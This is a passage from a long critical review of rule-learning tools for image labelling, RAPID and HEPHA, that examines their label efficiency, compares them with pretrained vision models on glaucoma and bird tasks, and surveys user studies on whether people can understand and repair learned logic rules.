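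*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) gives an example from outside image labelling of how the wrong strategy can add work. It simulated four ways of choosing which CVs a committee should label for a program that sorts applicants. Uncertainty sampling was the worst of the four. The committee's total effort came to 81.7% of the pool, against 69.1% with random choice, and 82% of the CVs it had to label were irrelevant. However, uncertainty sampling never lost a relevant applicant, while random choice lost 3 to 4% of them. A pathologist looking for rare tumours might accept the extra work to avoid missing any.

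Difficult images also take longer to label. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, point out that an expert can confirm a clear example in seconds but may need extensive analysis for an ambiguous one, and that simulated annotators don't reflect this difference in time. RAPID's script labelled hard images as easily as clear ones. A specialist might label three easy images in the time it takes to label one conflicted image, which would cancel much of the advantage in hit rate.

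### Which rule to repair, and with which object

The images that RAPID or HEPHA suggests can't be used to measure how accurate the rules are. On the traffic scenes, the estimated accuracy would be about 23% using the images chosen by conflict and diversity, but it is near 58% using the random sample. McEwen and colleagues therefore treat an expert's time as a single budget, B = B_train + B_val, which covers the labels used to train a model and those used to test it. They found that studies of active learning almost never count the time spent on test labels.

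HEPHA's holdout set is that second part. The panel showing accuracy on this set for each class also points users to the rule that needs work. All 16 participants in the user study agreed that this helped them refine the rules. With ten images per class, though, the panel can easily point to the wrong rule. If one rule really recognises 80% of its class and another 70%, the better rule will score lower about 22% of the time, and the two will tie another 18% of the time.

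A different rule may also cause a low figure. Suppose four of the ten holdout kitchens show a table but no cabinet, because the cabinets are outside the frame. The conference-room rule covers all four, and the kitchen rule, "has a cabinet", covers none. The panel would show 60% for kitchens and perhaps 100% for conference rooms, and if the user edited only the kitchen rule, the conference-room rule would still cover those four kitchens. The conflict score would also miss similar pictures in the main collection, since exactly one rule covers each of them. Showing which class the missed kitchens were assigned to would make the cause obvious.

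HEPHA's other prompt helps users who are editing a clause and have to pick an object from a long list. It ranks the objects by TF-IDF, the text-search measure behind RAPID's predicate filter:

importance(x) = (average number of x per image) × log(number of images / number of images with x)

The table applies this to an invented collection of 100 conference rooms, 100 kitchens and 100 bedrooms, using natural logarithms:

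| Object | Where it appears | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| chair | 150 images, six in each | 2.08 |
| bed | every bedroom, one in each | 0.37 |
| potted plant | 100 images, spread evenly over the classes | 0.37 |
| microphone | 15 conference rooms, one in each | 0.15 |
| person | 270 images, one in each | 0.09 |

The ranking puts "person" at the bottom, as intended, and one participant named this as a favourite feature. But it doesn't distinguish the bed from the potted plant, because the formula doesn't use the class labels. It also ranks chairs far higher only because they come in groups, and ranks the microphone low although it appears only in conference rooms. Ten of the 16 participants found these suggestions useful, and 11 found the suggested images useful. The version of HEPHA without rule editing still suggested images, so the study can't measure how much the suggested images improved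 the results.

HEPHA calculates the ranking when the user uploads the collection, before anyone has labelled the training images. After a few rounds it could switch to FOIL's gain, calculated on the images that the clause still covers. In the invented collection, a dozen labelled rooms would probably be enough to move the bed above the plant in the ranking.

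## Accuracy from few labels and few corrections

RAPID labelled between 83% and 88% of the test images correctly on its four tasks, using 12 to 39 labelled images per task. So few labels can be enough partly because the learner chooses from a fairly small set of possible rules. But RAPID also had help from extractors trained on other people's annotations and from rules its researchers had written beforehand, and the experiments suggest that this help mattered at least as much.

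### Counting the possible rules

A rule that is often wrong is unlikely to fit many labelled images by luck. Call a rule "bad" if it mislabels more than a share ε of all images. It then has a chance of less than 1 − ε of getting a random image right, and less than (1 − ε)^m of getting m random images right. If the learner chooses among H rules, at most H of them are bad. As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, the chance that at least one bad rule fits all the labels is therefore at most H(1 − ε)^m. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

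m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

*Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019) calls this the Blumer bound and uses it to compare ILP systems.

Take a vocabulary of ten predicates. With negation they give 20 literals, which form 210 clauses of one or two literals, including a few useless ones such as "a table and no table". Up to three of these clauses can be combined in 1,543,675 ways. For an error of at most 10% (ε = 0.1) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is (14.25 + 3.00) / 0.1, or 173 examples after rounding up. Larger vocabularies need more:

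| Predicates | Longest clause | Possible rules of up to three clauses | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 literals | 1.5 million | 173 |
| 50 | 2 literals | 21 billion | 268 |
| 112 (RAPID's bird attributes) | 3 literals | about 10¹⁸ | about 445 |

Fifty predicates allow about 14,000 times as many rules as ten do, but the number of examples grows by only 55% because the formula takes the logarithm of H.

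Relational rules need more examples because each predicate can apply to different variables. According to *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020), which introduced the Popper system, a predicate with *a* arguments gives vᵃ possible literals when a clause may use *v* variables. Ten predicates with two arguments each and three variables therefore give 90 literals instead of ten. Without negation, this raises the bound for three clauses of two literals from 133 examples to 262. Useful relational clauses are usually longer, such as the clause for a tumour that touches fat, which has five literals.

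Removing predicates that the rule doesn't need lowers the bound on the number of examples. *Forgetting to learn logic programs* (2019) proves this for learners that fill in templates for clauses. Halving the number of predicates halves the choices for each place in a clause. Three clauses, each with a conclusion and two conditions, have nine such places, so the set of possible rules becomes 2⁹ = 512 times smaller and the bound falls by about 62 examples. This benefit disappears if the learner drops a predicate that the correct rule needs. RAPID's filter would do this to "no cabinet" if its threshold were too high.

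If the specialist locks one correct clause of a rule in the ten-predicate vocabulary, only 21,946 of the 1.5 million possible rules remain, and the bound falls from 173 examples to 130. By this arithmetic, one correct edit saves roughly 43 labels. A wrong edit can exclude the correct rule, and further labels cannot recover it while the lock remains.

### What the bound does not predict

The bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, whatever the correct rule is and however the images vary, so a particular task usually needs far fewer. With 30 labels and ten predicates, the formula guarantees only an error of at most 57%, which is worse than tossing a coin between two classes. RAPID did far better with about as many labels and a larger vocabulary. The bound is therefore a poor forecast of accuracy, though it is useful for comparing rule languages.

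It also assumes that the labelled images are a random sample, but RAPID and HEPHA pick the images on which their rules conflict. And it assumes that some rule in the language is correct, which may not be true if the vocabulary lacks something the specialist looks for, such as small bleeds near the optic disc.

A different formula applies when no rule is perfect. Having (ln H + ln(2/δ)) / 2ε² examples is enough to be 95% confident that every rule's error on the labelled images is within ten percentage points of its true error. For the ten predicates this comes to 897 examples, about five times as many as before.

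Neither formula depends on the rules being written in logic. A decision tree that can express the same rules has the same bound, and so would a table of unreadable codes if there were equally few of them. The number of possible classifiers also doesn't explain why neural networks work. A classifier with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each can take 2³²⁰⁰⁰ forms, so the bound would be about 222,000 examples. Yet classifiers with many more weights can learn to recognise birds from a few hundred photographs if they start from good features. A small rule language does protect against accidental fits, but only a direct comparison can show whether a network needs more labels.

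### RAPID against fine-tuned networks

Wang and colleagues compared RAPID with pretrained image classifiers on four tasks: glaucoma, three species of bird, occupations and traffic scenes. RAPID received three labelled images per round, up to 60. The classifiers received 30 images per class for fine-tuning, or 60 for glaucoma and 90 for the birds, so they had more labels than RAPID eventually used.

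The reported percentages fit test sets of about 61 eyes, 36 birds, 60 people at work and 84 traffic scenes. The table uses these sizes to calculate 95% confidence intervals for RAPID's accuracy:

| Task | RAPID | 95% interval | Best network | RAPID's lead, in test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glaucoma | 85% | 74–92% | 74% | about 7 of 61 |
| birds | 86% | 71–94% | 74% | about 4 of 36 |
| occupations | 88% | 78–94% | 98% | about −6 of 60 |
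| traffic scenes | 83% | 74–90% | 93% | about −8 of 84 |

RAPID was more accurate than the networks on the two tasks that need specialist knowledge and less accurate on the two everyday ones. Each specialist result is weak evidence on its own. The bird result depends on about four photographs, and the best network's 74% lies well inside RAPID's interval. For glaucoma, the best network's score lies right at the edge of the interval. Across both specialist tasks, RAPID labelled 11 or 12 more of the 97 images correctly, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The evidence that RAPID is worse on the everyday tasks is a little stronger, since both network scores lie above RAPID's intervals. The networks' scores are uncertain too, and knowing which images each system got wrong would allow a sharper test than comparing the totals.

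These intervals account only for random variation in the choice of test images. Different starting images could also have led to a different rule, particularly because the first round used only three.

Differences in pretraining and feature extraction plausibly explain the pattern of wins and losses. Networks pretrained on everyday photographs have already learned about kitchens, classrooms and trucks, so a few dozen labels are enough to adapt them. RAPID reduces the same photographs to a list of detected objects and discards everything else. Fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye, look nothing like everyday photographs, so general pretraining helps less there, while an extractor that measures the cup and the disc supplies the relevant quantity. Birds fit this explanation less well because everyday photographs include plenty of them, but telling one warbler from another depends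 on small details.

Another problem is that a script stood in for the specialist, editing the learned clauses with rules the researchers had written. The final accuracy therefore shows what the system can achieve when the corrections come from somebody who has already worked out good rules and knows the vocabulary. An ophthalmologist might edit less consistently, or know something the researchers' rules left out. Zhou and colleagues report that HEPHA reached average accuracies of 87% to 91% with real participants, but none of them were specialists.

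### Edits, learner or extractor?

Wang and colleagues also ran RAPID on the labels alone, without rule editing. Accuracy on the birds fell from 86% to 67%, or from about 31 correct photographs to 24, which is below the best fine-tuned network's 74%. RAPID's lead on this task therefore came from the edits, which were derived from the researchers' rules. It would be useful to test those handwritten rules on the same photographs with no learning at all. If they scored 86% by themselves, the learner would have contributed little.

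In other variants, Wang and colleagues kept the extracted facts but replaced ILP with a standard learner. They tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones; a support vector machine, which separates the classes by the widest gap it can find; and a neural network. The random forest beat the fine-tuned networks on both specialist tasks.

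This is probably the most informative result in the paper, because a random forest has no logical clauses and nobody edits it, so its advantage over the networks must come mostly from the facts. On the birds, the forest also did better than RAPID without editing, which scored 67%, but a gap of a few photographs on a test set of 36 could easily be due to chance.

The extractor therefore probably accounts for a large part of RAPID's lead over the networks, and ILP probably contributes indirectly, by learning rules that people can correct to raise the accuracy. Changing a random forest in the same way would mean altering hundreds of trees. If this reading is right, the method's accuracy in practice depends on whether specialists make good edits, which can't be tested with a script.

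### The annotation behind the extractors

RAPID's 12 to 39 labels don't include the work that went into its extractors. For glaucoma, the extractor is BEAL, a segmenter that another group, Wang, Yu and colleagues, described in *Boundary and Entropy-driven Adversarial Learning for Fundus Image Segmentation* (2019). They trained it on 400 photographs from the REFUGE collection, each with an outline of the disc and one of the cup. That makes 800 outlines, at least 20 for every label RAPID needed.

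These outlines took specialists' time. *Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Glaucoma Detection from Fundus Images Using Multi-Backbone Segmentation* reports that seven ophthalmologists annotated REFUGE and another reviewed the result. They also recorded whether each person had glaucoma. Anyone with BEAL's training data therefore already has 400 labelled eyes, and could fine-tune a network on those instead of on 60. In RAPID's experiment, RAPID benefits from the 400 photographs but the fine-tuned network does not.

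The networks had also learned from labels that aren't included in the count. Classifiers of this kind usually start from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs of everyday things. But crowd workers can label those photographs, and none of the labels concern the optic disc. For the birds, RAPID's attribute predictors had learned from thousands of photographs in the same collection that supplied the test species.

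Leaving the extractor out of the count is reasonable only when a task needs no new predicates. An extractor for the cup and the disc is built once, and a hospital can then use it for any number of tasks that depend on them. But an ophthalmologist who wants rules about small bleeds has to find a bleed detector or annotate enough photographs to train one, and the full count is then in the hundreds of images, not the dozens.

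#### Had BEAL already seen the eyes?

RAPID took its eye photographs from REFUGE, RIM-ONE-r3 and Drishti-GS. BEAL was trained on the 400 outlined REFUGE images, along with all 159 photographs in RIM-ONE-r3 and all 101 in Drishti-GS, which were used without their outlines.

Wang, Yu and colleagues used them to adapt the segmenter to new cameras. One part of the system learns to identify which collection a photograph belongs to from the predicted outlines, and the segmenter trains until that part can't. This makes the outlines on the new photographs as clean and confident as those on the familiar ones. The technique is legitimate, but it adapts BEAL to the same photographs on which RAPID may have tested its rules. A clinic with a different camera would have to repeat the adaptation or use BEAL without it.

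The paper's own measurements show how much difference this makes. They use the *Dice score*, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and the true outline, divided by the sum of their areas, so that 1 is a perfect match. For the cup, the score with and without the adaptation was:

| Collection | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| RIM-ONE-r3 | 0.779 | 0.810 |
| Drishti-GS | 0.841 | 0.862 |

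The gain is modest, so the overlap probably inflated RAPID's accuracy only a little. BEAL never received the diagnoses either, so it could not have passed them on. Judging by the scores, the measurements are still rough. An outline that lies entirely inside the true cup and has a Dice score of 0.81 covers only 68% of the cup's area. An eye with a true cup-to-disc ratio of 0.42 would then measure 0.29 and fall on the "normal" side of RAPID's threshold of 0.31. Errors that shift the outline without changing its size do not affect the ratio.

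Current work handles such overlaps more strictly. *GlaucomaMarker* (2026) compares nine models for detecting glaucoma and reports no Drishti-GS results for four of them. Two of these have the collection listed in their pretraining data, and the other two build on one of those models or its data. An equally strict test of RAPID would use a collection that was not used to train BEAL.

### Tomato leaves

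Research outside RAPID also supports the claim that ILP learns well from few images, though this support is weaker than it first appears. In *Few-Shot Learning for Plant Disease Classification Using ILP*, Varghese, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested three ILP systems, including Aleph and their own PyGol, on photographs of tomato leaves that were healthy or had one of nine diseases. They drew collections of 6, 10, 50 and 100 photographs per class and used half of each for training, so the smallest experiment had three training photographs per class.

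Their extractor has no learned parts and so no hidden labels, which is an advantage over RAPID. It separates the leaf from its background and calculates 13 texture measurements, based on how often pixels of different brightness occur side by side. A program then converts each measurement to "low", "medium" or "high". But a plant pathologist who recognizes a disease by brown spots with a yellow halo would have trouble judging a rule about texture statistics.

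Varghese and colleagues report that two ILP systems, PyGol and Aleph, clearly outperformed seven statistical methods and two simple neural networks. The ILP systems' accuracy was nearly always between 80% and 100%. But the task in each run was only to decide whether a leaf had one particular condition, which nine in ten leaves did not have. A program that always answered "no" would be 90% accurate, which is also roughly the median accuracy of the other methods.

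F1 is more informative here because the always-"no" program scores zero. The two ILP systems also did best by this measure, and among the rest only the decision tree reached an average of 0.5. With classes this lopsided, answering "yes" to half of the leaves at random would give an F1 of about 0.17, so Varghese and colleagues are incorrect to regard anything below 0.5 as worse than random. Some of the methods they dismiss may have learned something.

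The imbalanced design probably hurt ILP's competitors most. A statistical learner can reduce its average error by ignoring the rare class, whereas an ILP system has to find clauses that cover the positive examples. The usual remedies are to give the rare class more weight or to let the learner choose among all ten classes at once. Varghese and colleagues also tried a convolutional network, the standard type for images, but left out its results because it always predicted the majority class. They still list it in their conclusion among the methods that ILP outperformed.

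The smallest test set also contains only three leaves with the disease in question, so missing one lowers recall by a third. The study didn't compare ILP with a large pretrained vision model, which is the main alternative today for anyone with few labels. It is decent evidence that ILP can get something useful out of a few crude texture measurements, but it doesn't establish that ILP is the best way to classify leaves when photographs are scarce.

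### Few labels with current vision models

Since RAPID's experiments, the usual way to learn from few images has changed. Researchers now often leave a large pretrained model unchanged and train only a simple classifier on the numbers it computes for each image, instead of fine-tuning the whole network. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) does this with a compact version of DINOv3, which learned from a larger model trained on about 1.7 billion web images. This type of training, called self-supervised, uses no labels; the model learns, for example, to compute similar numbers for different parts of the same picture.

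#### Birds

The best comparison for RAPID's bird task uses the same public collection, but all 200 species instead of three. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025), a simple classifier on the features of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, reached these accuracies:

| Training images | Accuracy over 200 species |
|---|---|
| one random photograph per species | 64.4% |
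| one typical photograph per species | 78.5% |
| one synthetic image per species | 86.0% |
| the full training set | 90.2% |

The first row is the fairest measure of learning from few labels, because choosing the typical photographs and designing the synthetic images both required the full labelled training set. Even so, 64% from a single photograph per species is impressive when guessing would score 0.5%. RAPID's 86% was for three species, where guessing scores 33%, and it used a few dozen photographs as well as the edits. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because RAPID's three species include warblers that are easy to confuse. But DINOv2 with 30 photographs of each species would very likely score higher than the 74% of the strongest competing method tested against RAPID.

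Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of pretrained model. With one random photograph per species, it ranged from 19% for MoCo-v3 to 64% for DINOv2. With the full training set, *DINOv3* (2025) reports 92.4% for its largest model.

Asking a vision-language model directly, without training photographs, still works less well for such fine distinctions. When Yu and colleagues asked the open model InternVL3 multiple-choice questions about the same birds, it identified the broad class correctly 99% of the time, the genus 88% and the species only 60%. A few labelled photographs and a good set of features seem to be more useful than the names of the birds, at least for models of this size.

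#### Eyes

The evidence for glaucoma is less clear, partly because few studies use as few as a dozen labels. Most of them report the *AUROC*, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC can't be compared directly with RAPID's accuracy, which depends on one threshold.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model?*, fine-tuned DINOv2, a general image model, and RETFound, a model pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images. On one glaucoma collection, DINOv2 scored 0.958 and RETFound 0.940. When the researchers reduced the training data in steps to 10%, the two models still performed about as well as each other on glaucoma. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) also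 found that a general model did at least as well as a retinal one, using full training data. A small general model classified glaucoma with 93.2% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for a version of RETFound more than ten times the size of the smallest model tested.

Some retinal models need no labels from the collection they are tested on. FLAIR, which learned from eye photographs paired with disease names, scored an AUROC of 0.918 for glaucoma on REFUGE in *Context-Aware Vision Language Foundation Models for Ocular Disease Screening in Retinal Images* (2025). A specialist could use such a model without labelling anything, but its pretraining still relies on labels, as in BEAL.

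Other results are more mixed. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a review, concludes that RETFound's advantage is clearest when a task has only a few hundred labels and shrinks or vanishes when labels are plentiful. Arellano and Orlando (2025), in *Evaluating Fundus-Specific Foundation Models for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection*, found that a small conventional network matched or beat both RETFound and FLAIR at detecting diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the retina. *MM-Retinal V2* (2025) found that no model was best on every collection of fundus photographs and in every setting. A specialist with 30 labelled eyes would find it hard to know in advance which model to pick.

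Pretraining a deep learning model is also expensive, but it doesn't have to take up specialists' time. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* estimates that the final training run of RETFound's version for fundus photographs cost over $10,000 in computing. That run used 900,000 photographs, most of them not public, but they needed no labels. BEAL needed far fewer images, but a specialist had to draw or check the outlines for each one.

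#### A new hospital

Networks remain weak on photographs from collections they were not trained on. When Hou and colleagues trained their models on one glaucoma collection and tested them on another, PAPILA, the best AUROC was 0.625 and RETFound's was 0.558, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Patients, cameras and diagnostic standards differ between collections, and a network can learn features of the first collection that are uninformative in the second.

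A rule about the cup-to-disc ratio could have an advantage here, because a ratio of two areas doesn't depend on the photograph's colour or brightness. The segmenter that measures the areas does depend on them, which is why BEAL's designers had to adapt it. The threshold of 0.31 may also be wrong if the new hospital applies a different standard of diagnosis. A specialist can correct that one number after looking at a few eyes near the cut-off, whereas a network would need new labels and more training. RAPID's experiments don't test this, because its training and test photographs come from the same three collections. A fair test would give RAPID and a simple classifier on DINOv3 or FLAIR features the same 30 labelled eyes from one hospital, and compare them on photographs from another hospital that neither system nor its extractor had seen.

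## Whether people can read and repair the rules

If a real specialist edited RAPID's rules instead of a script, the results would depend on whether that person could read a rule, see what was wrong with it and make a good edit.

### Two of RAPID's rules

RAPID's glaucoma threshold, a cup-to-disc area ratio of 0.31, is close to the range that ophthalmologists find suspicious or slightly below it. Ophthalmologists usually estimate the vertical ratio, and many become suspicious when it exceeds 0.6 or 0.7, or when a patient's two eyes differ by more than 0.2. If the cup and the disc have the same shape, an area ratio of 0.31 corresponds to a vertical ratio of about 0.56. The vertical ratio can be higher in glaucoma because the cup often lengthens vertically. For example, an oval cup that takes up 0.65 of an oval disc's height and 0.48 of its width has an area ratio of 0.65 × 0.48, or about 0.31.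 An ophthalmologist would probably accept the rule as a warning sign but not as a diagnosis, because some healthy eyes have large cups and a diagnosis also depends on other signs, such as gaps in the patient's field of vision.

A specialist who overlooked the word "area" might think 0.31 is far too low and raise it to 0.6. An area ratio of 0.6 equals a diameter ratio of 0.77, and the edited rule would classify all three of the invented glaucoma eyes from earlier (0.33, 0.42 and 0.55) as normal.

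Specialists can also catch a bad rule early by reading it. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 26.23% after the first round on the glaucoma task and 73.77% after the second. The two figures sum to exactly 100%, as they would if the second pair of rules reversed every label, perhaps because the first pair treated small cups as the sign of disease. An ophthalmologist reading the rules would quickly spot such a mistake, without having to label more images.

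The rule for the orange-crowned warbler is much harder to assess. It has 15 clauses, and these are seven of them in plain words:

| Clause | The bird has |
|---|---|
| 1 | eyes that aren't black |
| 3 | black eyes, and legs that aren't black |
| 5 | a plain head, and legs that aren't black |
| 6 | a yellow nape, and legs that aren't black |
| 7 | a yellow under-tail and buff legs |
| 14 | yellow legs and a black belly |
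| 15 | a red breast |

Clauses 1 and 3 can be simplified. If a bird's legs aren't black, clause 3 covers it when its eyes are black and clause 1 covers it when they aren't. With E for black eyes and L for black legs:

¬E ∨ (¬L ∧ E) = ¬E ∨ ¬L

Together, the two clauses cover every bird except those with both black eyes and black legs. Clauses 5 and 6 are therefore redundant, as are clauses 7 and 14 if each bird has only one leg colour. The red-breast clause and the eight clauses missing from the table can only change the result for birds with black eyes and black legs.

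The rule is badly wrong as a description of the species. It would classify a yellow-eyed owl as an orange-crowned warbler. Real orange-crowned warblers have dark eyes and never have red breasts. RAPID's rule for the Nashville warbler accepts any bird shaped like a sandpiper. However, the rules only had to separate three species, and they did that fairly well.

The rule probably has so many clauses because the extractor makes mistakes. RAPID's attribute predictors learned from a single list of attributes per species, so if they made no mistakes, every orange-crowned warbler would have the same facts and one clause would be enough. The red-breast clause may exist only because a predictor once predicted a red breast for a labelled warbler. The rule grew from one clause in round 1 to four in round 5 and 15 in round 13, while accuracy on the three species rose from 22% to 64% and then 86%. By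 then the three rules had 29 clauses for 39 labelled photographs, which is close to memorising each photograph. Some of the clauses may also come from the handwritten rules that the script used for its edits.

Even someone who understands this rule can't always predict the label. A bird with a grey forehead and pale legs satisfies the rules for both the orange-crowned and the Nashville warbler. According to Wang and colleagues, RAPID then chooses the rule with the highest clause satisfaction ratio, but every rule that covers a photograph has a ratio of 1, so the ratio doesn't distinguish between the two.

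Both rules are readable, in that a patient reader can work out which clause applied, but only the glaucoma rule has content that a specialist would endorse. An ornithologist could probably write a new warbler rule faster than they could repair the old one.

### HEPHA's user study

Zhou and colleagues tested HEPHA with their 16 participants over video calls. After 15 minutes of training, each participant did three labelling tasks. The tasks came from four collections: 400 photographs of four warbler species, 305 of healthy and glaucomatous eyes, 300 of people at work and 300 of rooms. The participants tried three tools: HEPHA, a version of it that let them label images but not edit rules, and a tool that trained a small neural network, ResNet-18, on their labels. They had 20 minutes per task and could stop early once accuracy passed 60%.

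| | Birds and eyes | Occupations and rooms |
|---|---|---|
| HEPHA's accuracy | over 87% | over 91% |
| Lead over the version without editing | 9 points | 9.6 points |
| Lead over ResNet-18 | 42 points | 40 points |
| Time compared with the version without editing | 5 to 6 minutes longer | within 1.5 minutes |
| Time compared with ResNet-18 | 3 to 7 minutes shorter | 5 to 6 minutes shorter |

The comparison with the version without editing is more informative, because the two tools share the same extractor and learner. On the bird and eye tasks, people who could edit also worked for longer, which may explain part of their lead. But on the everyday tasks the times were similar and the lead was just as large, so editing probably helped, though how much is uncertain. If each participant used a different tool for each task, only about four people tried each combination of tool and collection,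 and one or two quick learners could shift an average by several points.

Editing the rules didn't always reduce labelling either. Compared with people using the version without editing, HEPHA's users labelled 11% less of the bird collection (about 44 photographs) but 6% more of the eye collection (about 18).

The lead of about 41 points over ResNet-18 is weak evidence about deep learning, because the network had barely learned anything. It averaged about 45% on the birds and eyes, while calling every eye normal (62%) and giving every bird the same species name (25%) would average 43.5%. A network of the same type reached 88% on occupations in RAPID's experiments after fine-tuning on 90 photographs, but in HEPHA's study the network averaged only about 51% on the two everyday tasks. A simple classifier on features from a current pretrained model would be a much stronger baseline.

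#### What the participants thought

Fourteen of the 16 participants found HEPHA the most helpful tool, and nine of those 14 praised the rule editing. Eight strongly agreed that HEPHA saves time, while four said the same of the version without editing. Yet that version was at least as fast on the everyday tasks and five to six minutes faster on the specialised ones. Control over the rules may make people feel they are working faster than they are.

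Participants also rated their workload on five scales. They reported less effort with HEPHA than without editing (p = 0.04), and thought they had performed better with it than with ResNet-18 (p = 0.0009). Zhou and colleagues found no significant differences in mental demand, hurry or frustration, and concluded that editing adds no burden. That conclusion is too strong for a study of 16 people, which could easily miss a moderate difference. The result for effort could also be due to chance. If the ten comparisons were independent and the tools didn't differ, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

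Twelve participants said the generated rules were easy to understand, but the study included no test of this, such as asking them which pictures a rule would cover. One participant noticed that accuracy rose as HEPHA's logic came closer to their own. This is encouraging, but the participant had helped to write those rules, which makes them easier to follow than 15 clauses produced by a learning program.

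None of the participants was a specialist. They learned about glaucoma and warblers from a tutorial, so on those tasks the study mainly tested whether people can turn a short lesson into rules. An ophthalmologist has the harder task of recognising criteria they may never have put into words and comparing them with the learner's. Eleven participants had some coding background, which makes "and", "or" and "not" less daunting. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that the bird and eye tasks are simple compared with pathology.

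### Do learned rules help people?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) write in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* that people can inspect the rules ILP learns and that the classifiers are therefore comprehensible. Experiments can test whether people who inspect the rules understand the classifiers.

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) modelled their test of whether people understand a logic program on reading comprehension exercises for schoolchildren. They define a program's comprehensibility as people's average accuracy when they use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly. Donald Michie's standard, that a learned rule should improve a person's performance, can then be tested by checking whether people who have seen the rule score higher than people who have seen only the examples.

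In one experiment, 43 students who knew the programming language Prolog worked on a made-up chemistry problem about which pairs of substances react. The hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent", linking two substances through a third, but the unfamiliar setting kept the students from recognising it. Of the 22 students who first had to find the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 then averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test with new cases. After reading the rules that an ILP system called Metagol had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24. The remaining 21 students, who saw the rules without trying to find them first, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

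The effect is large, and it is good evidence that people can apply a relational rule they couldn't have discovered. But the learned rule was correct, and the students only had to follow it. A specialist who corrects RAPID has to decide whether a rule is right, and the test didn't measure how well people can do that.

An earlier experiment in the same paper is more relevant to long rules. Seventy-eight students answered questions about four family relations. Some saw rules that used the words "father" and "mother", while others saw rules with meaningless codes. The familiar words made the rules easier to understand. Students who could say what a rule meant also did better on the questions. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 out of 7, against 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Only 32 of the 78 named that relation correctly. Its definition is short but recursive, meaning that it refers to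 itself, so following it takes more steps than its length suggests.

A shorter rule isn't necessarily much easier to understand. Muggleton and colleagues also expected an extra predicate for "parent" to help by shortening the rules, and it cuts the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight clauses to three. Even for that relation, they found only a weak effect (p = 0.09), and only for students who saw the codes and hadn't yet had to think of a name for the relation.

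#### When explanations do harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that learned rules can also make people worse at a task. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands so that players wouldn't recognise it. Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in 15 again. During training, everyone learned which moves were correct, but half also received explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that an ILP system had learned.

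The main analysis compared 29 people in each group, all crowd workers with middling scores at the start:

| Positions that the player can win in | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| one move | none found |
| two moves | better performance (p = 0.028) |
| three moves | worse performance (p = 0.005) |

The explanation for two-move wins is a short rule, which is to choose a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two of the three places needed to win, with the third still free. The explanation for three-move wins chains several such conditions over a series of moves. Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation has to fall within a "cognitive window", meaning that it is simple enough for people to learn and that applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The explanation for one-move wins fails the second condition because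 looking for the winning move is just as easy.

They express the first condition as a limit on the number of possible programs a person can search:

limit = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here *m* is the number of clause templates, *p* the number of predicates, *j* the largest number of conditions in a clause and *n* the number of clauses that people in the group can grasp. With four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions per clause, the limit is 1,024 programs for the crowd workers, who grasped about two clauses, and about a million for a group of students, who grasped four. The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses, which corresponds to about 34 billion programs.

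The limits of two and four clauses are less exact than they look, because Ai and colleagues estimated them from their own participants' written accounts of their strategies. The same people therefore supplied both the theory and the evidence for it. Ai and colleagues had also found no consistent effect of explanations in three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses. Still, the harm from the longest explanation is a useful warning about long rules such as RAPID's warbler rule, which has 15 clauses. However, that rule requires no planning ahead, and a specialist could keep it on the screen while using it.

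One possible remedy is to teach simple concepts before complex ones, which helped people understand more in a follow-up study, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022). An editor could show the clause that covers the most images first and the rare exceptions later. Better wording might also help, but it isn't easy to automate. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who studied alone, people who read explanations written with a language model and people who read short explanations by experts. It concludes that the language model's explanations aren't yet good enough for teaching.

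#### A test with pictures

People did not classify images in any of these experiments. *Explaining Machine Learned Relational Concepts in Visual Domains* comes closer, with a task in which people classified invented aerial views of ancient grave sites with the help of a computer system. The paper argues for verbal explanations even when the data are pictures, because words can state which values and relations were important. In its online experiment with 190 participants, verbal explanations improved both people's understanding of what the classification depended on and the joint performance of person and system on new cases.

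The explanations also made people trust the system more. This is welcome if the rules are right, but a specialist who trusts a rule because it reads well may check fewer of its labels.

### Evidence from clinicians

Research with medical staff has mostly collected opinions. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) reports interviews with ten people about three kinds of explanation: scores for how much each feature contributed, descriptions of what would have to change for a different result, and rules. The interviewees said that rules resemble the way they make decisions and help when someone really wants to understand a prediction. But they tended to prefer the scores, which they could take in at a glance, and two warned that a large number of rules might be too complicated to use on the spot.

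This needn't count against HEPHA, since labelling a collection of images is closer to research than to treating a patient. An ophthalmologist can spend ten minutes on a rule that will label thousands of photographs, but would find the same rule a nuisance if it appeared during every consultation.

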